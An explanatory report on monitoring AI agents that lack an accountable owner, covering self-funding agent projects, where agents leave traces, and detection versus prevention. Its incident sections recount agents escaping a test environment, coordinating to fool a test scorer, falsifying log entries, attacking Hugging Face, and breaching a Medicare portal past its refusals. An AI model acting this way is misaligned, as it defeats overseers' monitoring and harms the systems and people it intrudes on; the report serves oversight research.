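# Overseeing AI agents that have no owner: what monitoring and after-the-fact evidence can show

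## What is an AI agent without an owner, and what is a detection-based control?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Companies and private users have agents write code, answer customers, book travel and trade. Nearly all ways of keeping agents in check rely on an owner, meaning a person or organisation that sets the agent's rules, keeps its logs, hears when something goes wrong, can switch it off and answers for the damage. An *ownerless agent* is one with no owner who can be held to account, because none exists, the owner has gone, or nobody can work out who it is. Overseeing such an agent mostly means noticing what it does or reconstructing it later from records. A *detection-based control* is a safeguard that works this way, reporting an event without itself preventing it.

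*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter: software scrapes the web for articles, arranges them into an email and sends it to subscribers. If a language model chooses and writes the items, the newsletter becomes an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it works in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as sending an email, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next step.

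Several parties may be involved in running the newsletter. The *model developer* trained the model, which is a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. A *vendor* may run the model on its own servers and sell access, logging each call against an account. The model is then *vendor-hosted*, and the *account holder* is whoever's name is on that account. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change, limit or stop it. Here, that is whoever wrote the newsletter's instructions and can still log in to edit them. One person may fill several of these roles, but different people can also fill them, as when a shop assistant operates an agent on the shop's account. If the operator instead downloads the weights and runs the model on hardware they control or rent, the model is *self-hosted*. There is then no vendor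 between the operator and the model, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that the developer generally has no oversight of what other people do with it.

Fagan then supposes that the record of who owns the newsletter is lost, so nobody knows whose it is. The software would not detect the loss and would go on producing issues and making payments. A newsletter that relied on a vendor's model and an ordinary bank card would stop when the card expired and the vendor cut off access. Fagan's version keeps going because it also has automated payments and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement by themselves.

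### Four ways to have no owner

"No owner" runs together at least four situations, and they leave very different people in a position to help.

An agent's operator may have died or walked away. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of speculative design, imagines this for agents that run on a blockchain, a ledger and computing platform that thousands of independent machines maintain together so that no single party can turn it off. The operator dies, loses the cryptographic keys, or is an online collective whose members have stopped voting. The blockchain doesn't record the change. The agent stops only when its wallet is empty, and it resumes when anyone adds funds, even decades later. In one invented scene, the heirs have a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them. Legal title has passed to the heirs, but nobody has gained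 any control over the software.

Other agents do have an operator, who collects the proceeds and could perhaps stop the agent immediately, but outsiders cannot tell who it is. Fagan worries that an automated tax-filing service with untraceable owners could escape tax on its own income, undercut its honest competitors and gradually replace them. But concealment does not necessarily mean guilt, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for agent identity in China, insists that operators have legitimate privacy interests. Existing rules often overlook the problem. Of the six open-source software policies that *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares, four make "the contributor" responsible without addressing what happens when no human contributor exists.

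An agent may also have escaped. Its operator is then known and may be desperate to help, but the agent runs on machines the operator does not control. Whether an agent has escaped in this sense depends on where its weights are. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An essay on the site Hyperdimensional stresses that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's hardware. Although the agents had reached the public internet, someone could still have cut the power to the machines running them if other measures had failed. Cutting the power would not have stopped an agent that had copied its weights elsewhere.

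Finally, somebody may release an agent so that nobody has authority over it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call this "launch-and-detach". They expect some developers to do it as an open-ended experiment, giving the agent its own wallet and keeping no control, and they compare the motive to the one behind Bitcoin. The *Hyperdimensional* essay reports conversations with people, some of them well funded, who intend to do it. Agents created by other agents may also have no owner, even though nobody released them on purpose. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns such agents because no human gave the instruction to make them.

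Reid and colleagues describe two ways an agent can lack an accountable party. It can happen by design, when someone sets the agent up to act on its own behalf, or by circumstance, when the agent outlives its human principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) or becomes detached from them. They leave both cases to lawyers and legislators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the same two cases. Neither work's division includes agents whose operator is hidden, which makes sense in law because an accountable party does exist. It makes less sense for an outside observer. A newsletter may produce exactly the same emails, payments and server traffic whether its operator is hiding or dead, so the observer may have to act before knowing which is true.

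### Owning an agent, directing it, and losing it

The word "owner" can refer to two roles, which different people can hold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates them. It defines the owner as whoever keeps the agent running, directly or through someone else, and can suspend it or shut it down. The other role belongs to the principal who authorises the agent through a mandate, which is a record of what the agent may do on that principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it, which ends the agent's authority to act for them but does not shut the agent down. For example, a vendor may be able to shut down an agent whose mandate comes from a customer.

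Ferreira calls an agent "delegated" if it has a live mandate and "autonomous" if it has none, regardless of who owns it or where its goals came from. By this test most self-driving cars are delegated, because the owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. The principal is answerable for the agent through the mandate while it is live, and the current owner is answerable when there is no mandate. Ferreira therefore requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who keeps the power to shut it down in a way the agent cannot get around.

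So an agent with no mandate is not yet ownerless. Suppose the newsletter's creator dies while a vendor is hosting the whole agent. Nobody is left who can revise its instructions, but the vendor can still stop it. The reverse is possible as well: an agent on a blockchain might go on obeying a living principal whom no one, the principal included, has equipped with an off switch. The hard case is the one where both relations have lapsed. (Ferreira's "owner" is close to what "operator" means here, and it is the loss of the operator that makes an agent ownerless, whatever a property register may show.)

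A *rogue agent* acts against its operator's instructions or authorisation, whereas a *self-sovereign agent* pays for and sustains its own operation without continuing human involvement. Qu and colleagues give self-sovereign agents four properties: they work without real-time human oversight; they earn and spend enough to keep themselves going; they can move or copy themselves between computers, so that no single party can easily shut them down; and they can change their methods when conditions change. Qu and colleagues treat these properties as stages that agents may reach by degrees, and the agents they considered in April 2026 still mostly depended on computing power and accounts from a human operator.

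A rogue agent can still have an owner. The OpenAI agents were rogue, but they ran on their operator's hardware at their operator's expense. An ownerless agent also need not be rogue. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue the goals their developers gave them and do not rewrite those goals. Such an agent might be obeying an instruction that nobody is around to withdraw, and a monitor built to catch disobedience could run for years without flagging it. Qu and colleagues still expect trouble, since an agent rewarded for revenue may drift towards fraud or spam if those pay better.

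### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Safeguards differ in when they act. A *preventive control* blocks an action before it takes effect, as when the newsletter's payment provider refuses any charge above £50. A *detection-based control* identifies a problem and reports it, for example by sending an alert when the agent has mailed ten thousand strangers instead of four hundred subscribers. A *corrective control* limits or repairs the damage, such as when the operator suspends the agent and refunds the people it overcharged.

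Reid and colleagues put detection and correction into a single category, the recovery control, which both detects a failure under way and limits its consequences. Combining the two causes little trouble when the person who gets the alert can also act on it. With an ownerless agent, detection may work even when correction is impossible, so the two need separate names.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a system that detects but does not block. It compares records of an agent's behaviour with an *expectation baseline*, the written rules and required events that apply to the agent, and issues a finding when the two do not match. According to Brömme, a finding does not establish that anyone attacked the system, what anyone intended, or what caused the mismatch.

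Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event, and use "oversight" for governance and for whatever happens afterwards. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often finds them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. By these definitions, "detection-based control" is nearly a contradiction. Using "control" more loosely for any safeguard does no harm as long as nobody infers from the word that the safeguard prevents failures.

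Some oversight does aim to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, in which software monitors the system without day-to-day human involvement and alerts a person to step in when something unusual turns up. If that person can't intervene, the alert still arrives but the agent carries on. Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight depends on control. They also hold that no oversight is possible without the ability to detect failures, so on their account detection is necessary for preventive oversight but not sufficient.

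They also suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure of supervision when nothing better is available. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of an agent's activity and catches 80% of the failures within that, and someone fixes half of the failures it catches. The score is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. If nobody can fix anything, the score is zero however good the monitoring is. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) reaches a compatible view from the engineering side. It requires, among other things, a decision on each action before the action takes effect and an independent check of the outcome, and it holds that neither can replace the other.

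The product understates the value of detection in one respect. Manheim and Homewood list benefits of finding failures that nobody can reverse: managers have a reason to take more care, the same failure need not happen twice, and other firms get a warning. The first benefit disappears when the agent has no managers, but other firms can still use the warning. A bank or a hosting company that learns how an ownerless agent behaves can refuse to deal with it, even if it has no control over the agent. That is probably the best reason to keep detecting failures when nobody can correct them.

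### What an operator supplies

Hu and Fangting observe that logging, oversight, incident response and liability all depend on the link between an agent and the person behind it, and that much of what this person contributes goes unnoticed until it stops. None of the works above covers everything the person contributes, so the five-part list here combines what they say, in roughly the order in which an overseer would need each item.

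1. A standard of conduct. Nobody can call an agent's behaviour wrong without some account of what it should be doing. Written rules never cover everything, and Hu and Fangting, borrowing from work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compare them to an incomplete contract whose gaps the operator fills by being present. May the newsletter write to people who cancelled last year? If the instructions are silent, the operator decides.

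2. Access to records. The operator keeps the agent's logs or, as account holder, can ask the vendor for them.

3. Someone to receive an alarm. This has to be a person who understands the alert and regards it as their problem.

4. The power to stop the agent, whether by revoking its passwords, ending its funding or switching off the machine.

5. A party who answers for harm. Reid and colleagues hold that every agent should have an identifiable party responsible for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it.

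Parties other than the operator can sometimes provide these things. Vendors also keep logs, hosting companies can disconnect machines, and a court may find somebody else to pay. The question is which of the five are still available when there is no operator.

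## Do AI agents without owners exist yet?

Nobody has documented an agent that does everything a self-sovereign agent would have to do. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, though projects that year have come closer. Plenty of agents now hold money, look for paid work and stop when the money runs out. But in the cases where their accounts are public, a person or a company usually covers most of the cost.

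An agent can be ownerless without supporting itself. Its operator may be paying its bills while hiding, or an employer may still be paying for an agent that everyone has forgotten. So knowing how well agents can cover their own costs only partly answers whether ownerless agents exist.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels, and at each level something still ties the agent to people.

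1. *Tool-assisted.* A human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment. The sponsor can end the agent by closing the program or revoking its passwords.

2. *Economically self-sustained.* The agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one hosting company, or on an account that somebody had to prove their identity to open, so the host can shut it down however much money it has.

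3. *Replication-persistent.* The agent can start copies of itself on other machines, so no single host can end it as long as new copies appear faster than people remove them. It may still need human maintenance, because a platform that changes its rules can wipe out the agent's only way of earning.

4. *Fully self-sovereign.* The agent also revises its own methods and code, tests the changes and keeps the ones that work. Nobody has to direct it. Its goal still came from a developer, and it still has to buy computing power from someone.

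The levels measure what an agent can do without people, not whether anyone is answerable for it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money once an agent starts copying itself. Each copy can keep everything it earns, share a wallet with the developer and the other copies, or keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want to be paid. A court could look for whoever collects an agent's profits, and a developer with access to a shared wallet can also cut off the agent's funds by emptying it. The first agents to support themselves are therefore more likely to have a hidden owner than no owner.

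### What it takes to break even

The second level begins when the revenue an agent can expect on average over some period, such as a week, at least covers the cost of running it over that period. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C. The cost, C, consists of model calls, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and whatever the agent wastes on failed attempts.

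Suppose an agent does freelance jobs at $100 each, for customers who pay only if the work is good enough. All the figures here are invented. In a week it spends $60 on model calls, $10 on tools, $15 on a server, $5 on fees and $10 on retries, so C is $100. If it gets ten jobs a week, its income depends on how many it does well enough to be paid for.

Qu and colleagues took their evidence on that from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. At that rate, the agent in the example would earn an average of $25 a week and lose $75. That figure is now out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, the same agent would earn an average of $413 a week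 and clear $313.

But the agent is given each project in the index, whereas a freelancer has to find customers. If only two customers turn up each week and the agent spends the rest of its time, and the same $100, looking for more, its expected revenue falls to $82.60 and it loses money again, even though the quality of its work hasn't changed. Lower prices would have the same effect, since ten customers paying $20 each also bring in an expected $82.60. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition among agents will push the price of such work down until it barely covers their running costs.

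The score also leaves out what each attempt cost. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, a setting that uses more computing. Qu and colleagues complain that no thorough benchmark measures revenue and cost together, and their own examples don't pair the two either. They cite an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. These are different systems, and the $200 is revenue with no costs given, so subtracting $168 for a week of continuous running at $1 an hour leaves $32 that can't be treated as either system's profit.

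Breaking even on average does not guarantee survival either. An agent with $50 in its wallet can go broke in a bad first week even if it would have done well over a year. Qu and colleagues have their imagined agent keep a reserve for this reason.

### What the self-funding projects have earned

Two early cases made money from cryptocurrency rather than from work. One is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. A BBC headline in October 2025 called it a "crypto millionaire". Qu and colleagues class it as a partially self-sovereign agent that developers built to generate revenue, so presumably someone could still turn it off.

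According to Hu and Fangting, the agents on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and produce successor agents. They run on a network secured by trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent can keep its keys there, out of reach of the person who deployed it. There may be nobody who can order such an agent to stop, but it still has to pay for computing, and some of Spore.fun's agents have died out under market pressure.

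Qu and colleagues add that most projects of this kind rely on one source of income, usually meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on popularity. A meme coin can make an agent rich quickly without showing that anyone would pay for its work.

In February 2026 attention moved to Conway, a project by the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen. Bankless describes Automaton, Conway's free template for an agent that checks its wallet as it works, economises when the balance runs low and stops at zero. Wen's website announced that the first Automaton was already running and earning. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports thousands of agents running, some of which used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This report is evidence of spending, and it comes from Wen, who has infrastructure to promote.

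Several parties could probably stop a Conway agent. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, points out that the agents use existing models such as Claude and GPT, whose vendors can refuse to serve the agents. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes an open-source "body" joined to a closed-source "vital system", which suggests that Conway also keeps some control.

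Smaller projects have published better accounts, and most of them show dismal results. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife, gives the ledger of an agent with a budget of $30 a day. Its one contract brought in an average of 63 cents a day. The agent may be the "Sami" in *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, an item in the vendor Enterprise DNA's newsletter. That item describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own. Only Sami survived. If the two are the same agent, the grant and the contract together would have covered less than 22 days of spending. Somebody else would have supplied the remaining $1,720, and the agent would not have been self-employed.

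*I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54* (Olivia, 2026) gives a similar account of an agent that sells tools to programmers. The $54 is revenue before costs. Agents can be cheap to run, though. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (build or die, 2026) lists the eight highest-spending agents on another platform, which had spent a total of $51.73 in their lifetimes. That money came from deposits, so the low spending doesn't show that the agents earned enough to cover it.

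In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces an email he received from an agent that was being tested by its unnamed operator. The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and the operator also gave it a server and a separate budget for model calls. Even a success would have shown little about whether agents can fund themselves, because the operator paid for the server and model calls, the two largest costs.

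The biggest of the 2026 projects is iLands, which a company called PawLogic launched in July. Users create agents with a name, a memory and a balance of credits, and the agents can email strangers to offer their services. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) reports 77,508 active agents on 23 October. Smith (2026) reproduces a post by the founder, Kaixin Tang, on the project's finances as of August. A thousand credits are worth about $1 of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends 230 a day, or about 23 cents. At that rate, the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. An agent that runs out of credits goes dormant until it gets more.

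An agent needs to earn very little to keep running. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes agents asking for about $25 a job, and one sale at that price would keep an average agent running for more than three months. Even so, the agents collectively don't earn enough to cover their running costs. Inc. Russia, summarising a report in *Nature*, gives Tang's estimate that users still buy about 80% of the credits, and Tang also writes in a post that the company covers a lot of the computing cost.

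A few agents have done better. One called Pip received $20 and then $50 after the philosopher Henry Shevlin published its request for work, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. Bronsdon (2026) paid another agent for an article about its running costs, as described in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*. These customers seem to have been paying for novelty, and demand for that can't be enough to support 77,000 agents.

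PawLogic could still intervene, since all but 152 of the active agents were made on its platform. Tang apologised to Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who had received about 40 of the emails, and wrote that a review had found no human orchestration behind them. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) confirms that the company then added a way to unsubscribe. Perhaps nobody told the agents to write to Sebo, but a company could still change what they were able to send. However, Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that a co-founder would not guarantee that the platform could always stop malicious conduct.

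### Agents that outlast their creators

An ordinary agent left running after the person who set it up has moved on may be closer to ownerless than any of these. For example, an employee might set up an agent to send customers a weekly offer, then change jobs. The offers would keep going out as long as the agent's passwords worked and the company paid the vendor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that carry out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. It doesn't estimate how many there are, and no reliable public count seems to exist.

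Agents without owners would be difficult to count. A company would need a list that matches every agent to a current employee, and companies with such a list are the least likely to have lost track of their agents. Platform figures don't help much either. In an August post, Tang reported that 173 of 27,000 iLands agents were dormant, but the platform had launched only about four weeks earlier. Many starting balances could not yet have run out, so an agent whose user had lost interest within days could still have counted as active.

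An agent like this is orphaned rather than ownerless. Its creator has gone, but the company still operates it and can get the logs, cancel the account and answer for the damage. The company has lost the person who knew what the agent was for and would have understood an alarm. For Rosenbacke and colleagues, control requires somebody who can spot serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did, and who will face consequences for doing nothing. A company may have all of those powers spread across several departments and still have no such person. The agent becomes ownerless only if the company disappears too, and an ordinary vendor account will probably lapse soon after that.

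### Is it only a matter of time?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. Ball argues that an agent with a long-term goal will do better if it keeps its money, passwords and computing power, so a capable enough agent may protect them whatever its goal, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't value freedom. Many of the abilities involved are also useful to paying customers, which gives companies a reason to keep improving them. And no regulation or training method reaches every developer.

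Other sources emphasize the human role in agents' autonomy. The title of Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* quotes Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig. He argues that people provide the tasks, passwords, tools and access, and that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps in its instructions. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar claim about institutions, that people give control away "one delegation at a time".

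These positions conflict less than they appear to. Degioanni is right about how every agent described above began, including the $4.75. Ball's prediction is about what happens later, for example after a person gives an agent a wallet and then dies. Evidence against Ball would have to show that agents keep needing people, and the amount of such evidence depends on how the owner goes missing.

An agent whose creator has left usually still depends on whoever pays the bill. Among thousands of companies, some will almost certainly forget an agent, though no particular company is bound to.

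Some AI agents already have operators whom the people they contact cannot identify. Schneier's readers cannot tell who supplied the server and the wallet. Inc. Russia reports that an iLands agent asked the statistician Adrian Barnett for data on possibly fraudulent research, and that he refused partly because it was unclear who would benefit. PawLogic could perhaps have found out which user created that agent, even if Barnett could not.

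Escape is a difficult case for Degioanni's argument. People gave OpenAI's agents their task and tools in July 2026, but nobody gave them access to Hugging Face. Live Science also reports that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, in some cases after badly configured tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. Agents can evidently obtain things that nobody gave them, but they have not been shown to keep themselves running afterwards. The July agents never moved their weights off OpenAI's machines.

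Ball's case is strongest for deliberate release, because that takes only one willing person. Ball argues that self-sovereign agents will exist, though he thinks that operating independently may turn out to be unprofitable and that such agents may then be rare. The ledgers so far suggest that it is unprofitable. But a released agent need not make a profit if someone leaves it enough money. At Sami's $30 a day, $1,000 lasts 33 days. At the iLands average of 23 cents a day, it would last almost twelve years. PawLogic's subsidy probably makes that average lower than the full cost.

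## What can monitoring see when no operator cooperates?

An agent with enough money to run for years would leave traces with other people the whole time. It has to call a model, run on a machine, pay for both and act on somebody's website or inbox, and someone else could monitor each of these activities. An operator can usually see several of them at once and connect them. When the operator is dead, hiding or unwilling to help, the evidence is split among separate companies, which may not know that they are looking at the same agent.

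### Where an agent leaves traces

If the operator of the automated newsletter has vanished and the newsletter has begun mailing strangers, the best explanation would be in the agent's own log. The software around the model normally records each instruction, each tool call and its result, and many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning might show that the model mistook a list of people who cancelled for a list of people who forgot to renew, which records kept at the receiving end would not show. But the operator chose where to store the log, and if it is on the operator's own laptop, nobody else can read it.

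An agent can also falsify its log. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face intrusion (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The false stretches were all small. Some of the agents had worked out how to run one command while making it look as if they had run another. This seems to be a recent development, since METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that had reached 44 cases before July 2026, contains none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

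Some operators put a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the agent asks to send an email or make a payment, the gateway records the request, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows or refuses it. If the newsletter's operator installed one before vanishing, it will keep refusing the same kinds of requests, though nobody can update the rules and nobody reads the alerts. But a gateway can't detect an agent that never contacts it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, which comes from a company that builds such gateways, points out that checks on an agent's identity, permissions and actions all depend on the agent's participation. An operator who wants no record can leave the gateway out.

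The same paper proposes finding hidden agents by comparing lists, such as the code that could create an agent, the programs actually running and the passwords in use. A running program whose password appears in nobody's code is worth investigating. A company can make these comparisons inside its own network, but an outsider has none of the lists.

A model vendor sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model on every call, along with the time and the account. Because an agent's software feeds the result of each step back to the model, the vendor's records may contain most of what the agent read and decided, including the articles it scraped for the newsletter and the emails it drafted. The vendor can't tell whether the emails were sent. If an agent splits its calls between two vendors, each has only part of this record. An agent that runs a self-hosted model leaves no vendor records.

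The company that rents out the machine knows who the customer is, when the machine was running and roughly where its traffic went. It usually can't read encrypted traffic, and it can't look inside the sealed processors that Spore.fun's agents use. The customer may also be a bystander. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one of its agents took over someone else's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's customer records would have identified the person running the application, who had nothing to do with the attack.

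Banks and card companies record who paid whom, how much and when, and they generally have to check who their customers are. A public ledger such as a blockchain records transfers permanently for anyone to read, but it lists wallet addresses instead of names. A stranger can use it to estimate how long an agent's money will last. Neither record shows what the money was for. A $15 payment to a hosting company looks the same whether the server sends newsletters or guesses passwords.

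That leaves the websites, mail servers and people that the agent contacts. They can record each request, the network address it came from, the account name and whatever changed as a result. If harm to them is visible anywhere, it is visible in these records, which don't depend on the operator. But they see only their own part of the agent's activity and may not realise that they are dealing with an agent. *Five Primitives* notes that when an agent uses a person's password, every later log attributes the action to that person. Two services could compare their logs, but among many sessions some will match by chance.

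| Where | What it records | What it misses | Without an operator: vendor-hosted model | Without an operator: self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log and reasoning | Instructions, tool calls, results, written reasoning | Actions outside the logging software; the truth behind falsified entries | Out of reach, but the vendor may hold much of the same text | Out of reach unless someone obtains the machine |
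| Gateway | Each requested action and the decision on it | Actions that go around the gateway | Remains only if a third party runs it or the operator left it on | The same |
| Model vendor | Text in and out of each call, time, account | What other software did with the text; calls to other vendors | Remains for as long as the vendor keeps its logs | Does not exist |
| Hosting provider | Customer account, running time, network traffic | Encrypted content; the inside of a sealed processor | Remains while the agent rents a machine | Remains on rented hardware; does not exist on the operator's own |
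| Payment systems and public ledgers | Amount, time, payer and payee or their wallet addresses | What the payment was for; the name behind a wallet | Remains | Remains, but without payments for model calls |
| Services the agent touches | Requests, network addresses, account names, changes made | The agent's activity elsewhere, its model and its reasons | Remains | Remains |

Losing the vendor probably matters most, because the vendor is the only outsider that can follow an agent from one target to the next and read what it was trying to do. In the table, "remains" means only that the record exists, and someone still has to look at it.

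### Why reading a log can't block anything

Nearly all of these records describe things that have already happened. By contrast, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a hypothetical program, called a policy engine, that assesses an agent's next step before the agent takes it. For each rule, the engine estimates the probability that the step would break it. The estimate is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) with a value between 0 and 1, where A is the agent, P is the path of steps taken so far, s* is the proposed next step, and Σ is whatever the engine knows about other agents. The engine then combines the estimates into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of breaking at least one rule if the rules are independent.

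The path matters because a violation often consists of two steps that are harmless on their own. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both routine, but an email sent just after reading the database could be a leak.

Suppose the newsletter agent has opened a subscriber file rated 6 out of 10 for sensitivity and proposes to email somebody outside. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample rules divides the sensitivity by the maximum, which gives 0.6. Another gives a higher score the longer a task has been running; suppose it gives 0.5. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. If the operator has set the limit at 0.7, the engine blocks the email.

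If the same calculation runs on a log one second after the agent has sent the email, the score is still 0.8, but the engine can only raise an alert. A more accurate detector would have the same limitation. To block a step, the check has to sit between the agent and its tools, and only someone who controls the environment in which the agent runs can put it there. Kaptein and colleagues therefore describe checking logs afterwards as the only option for an organisation without that control, such as a business that uses another company's agent and receives its logs.

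People watching an ownerless agent are worse off than that business because nobody has agreed to send them logs. They can't block the email and may not be able to flag it. The mail provider sees the email but not the file the agent opened beforehand, so it can't check the agent's path. One of the sample rules prevents any agent from starting if its registration doesn't name an owner, but an agent can avoid that rule by running where registration isn't required.

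An alert may still prevent the agent's next step if somebody acts on it quickly enough. Kaptein and colleagues suggest using findings from logs to decide whether an agent may start another task, which works if someone starts its tasks. Services can also refuse the agent access. Checking actions in advance can fail, because an agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around the check. Kaptein and colleagues count this as an unsolved problem. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it in experiments.

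### Hugging Face, July 2026

Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well detection works when an agent does have an owner. OpenAI owned the agents in all three, and it has its own security staff and complete access to its agents' logs.

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, in a sealed-off computing environment. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several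 clusters.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses a language model to pick out real warnings from the daily noise. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. It correctly concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but it couldn't work out which model they used, or even whether it was vendor-hosted or self-hosted.

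The date of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face says only that it was earlier in the week of its post, which was published on a Thursday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, detection would have been on about 11 July.

OpenAI had been getting warnings for much longer. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but decided the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server, another alert led staff to take it offline and fix the weaknesses they found. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*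 (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board's significance.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. On 19 July, a third alert went off, this time about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. That was how Hugging Face learned the source, nine days after the break-in began and four days after it had announced it. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

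So the victim noticed before the operator did, but establishing whose agents were involved took records from both. Even then, a full reconstruction was difficult. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly $400,000 in free model use, but it still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents under investigation were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool monitoring it.

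### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The breach of an Australian government website happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but took far longer to become known. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released in parliament, puts the breach at around 4–5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had failed to get non-public data from one government body, and then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got in without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public files.

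No patient records appear to have been involved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed when an OpenAI agent breached Medicare. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an official investigation will look into why. The portal had responded to the agent's unusual requests with refusals, but evidently nobody drew the right conclusion from them.

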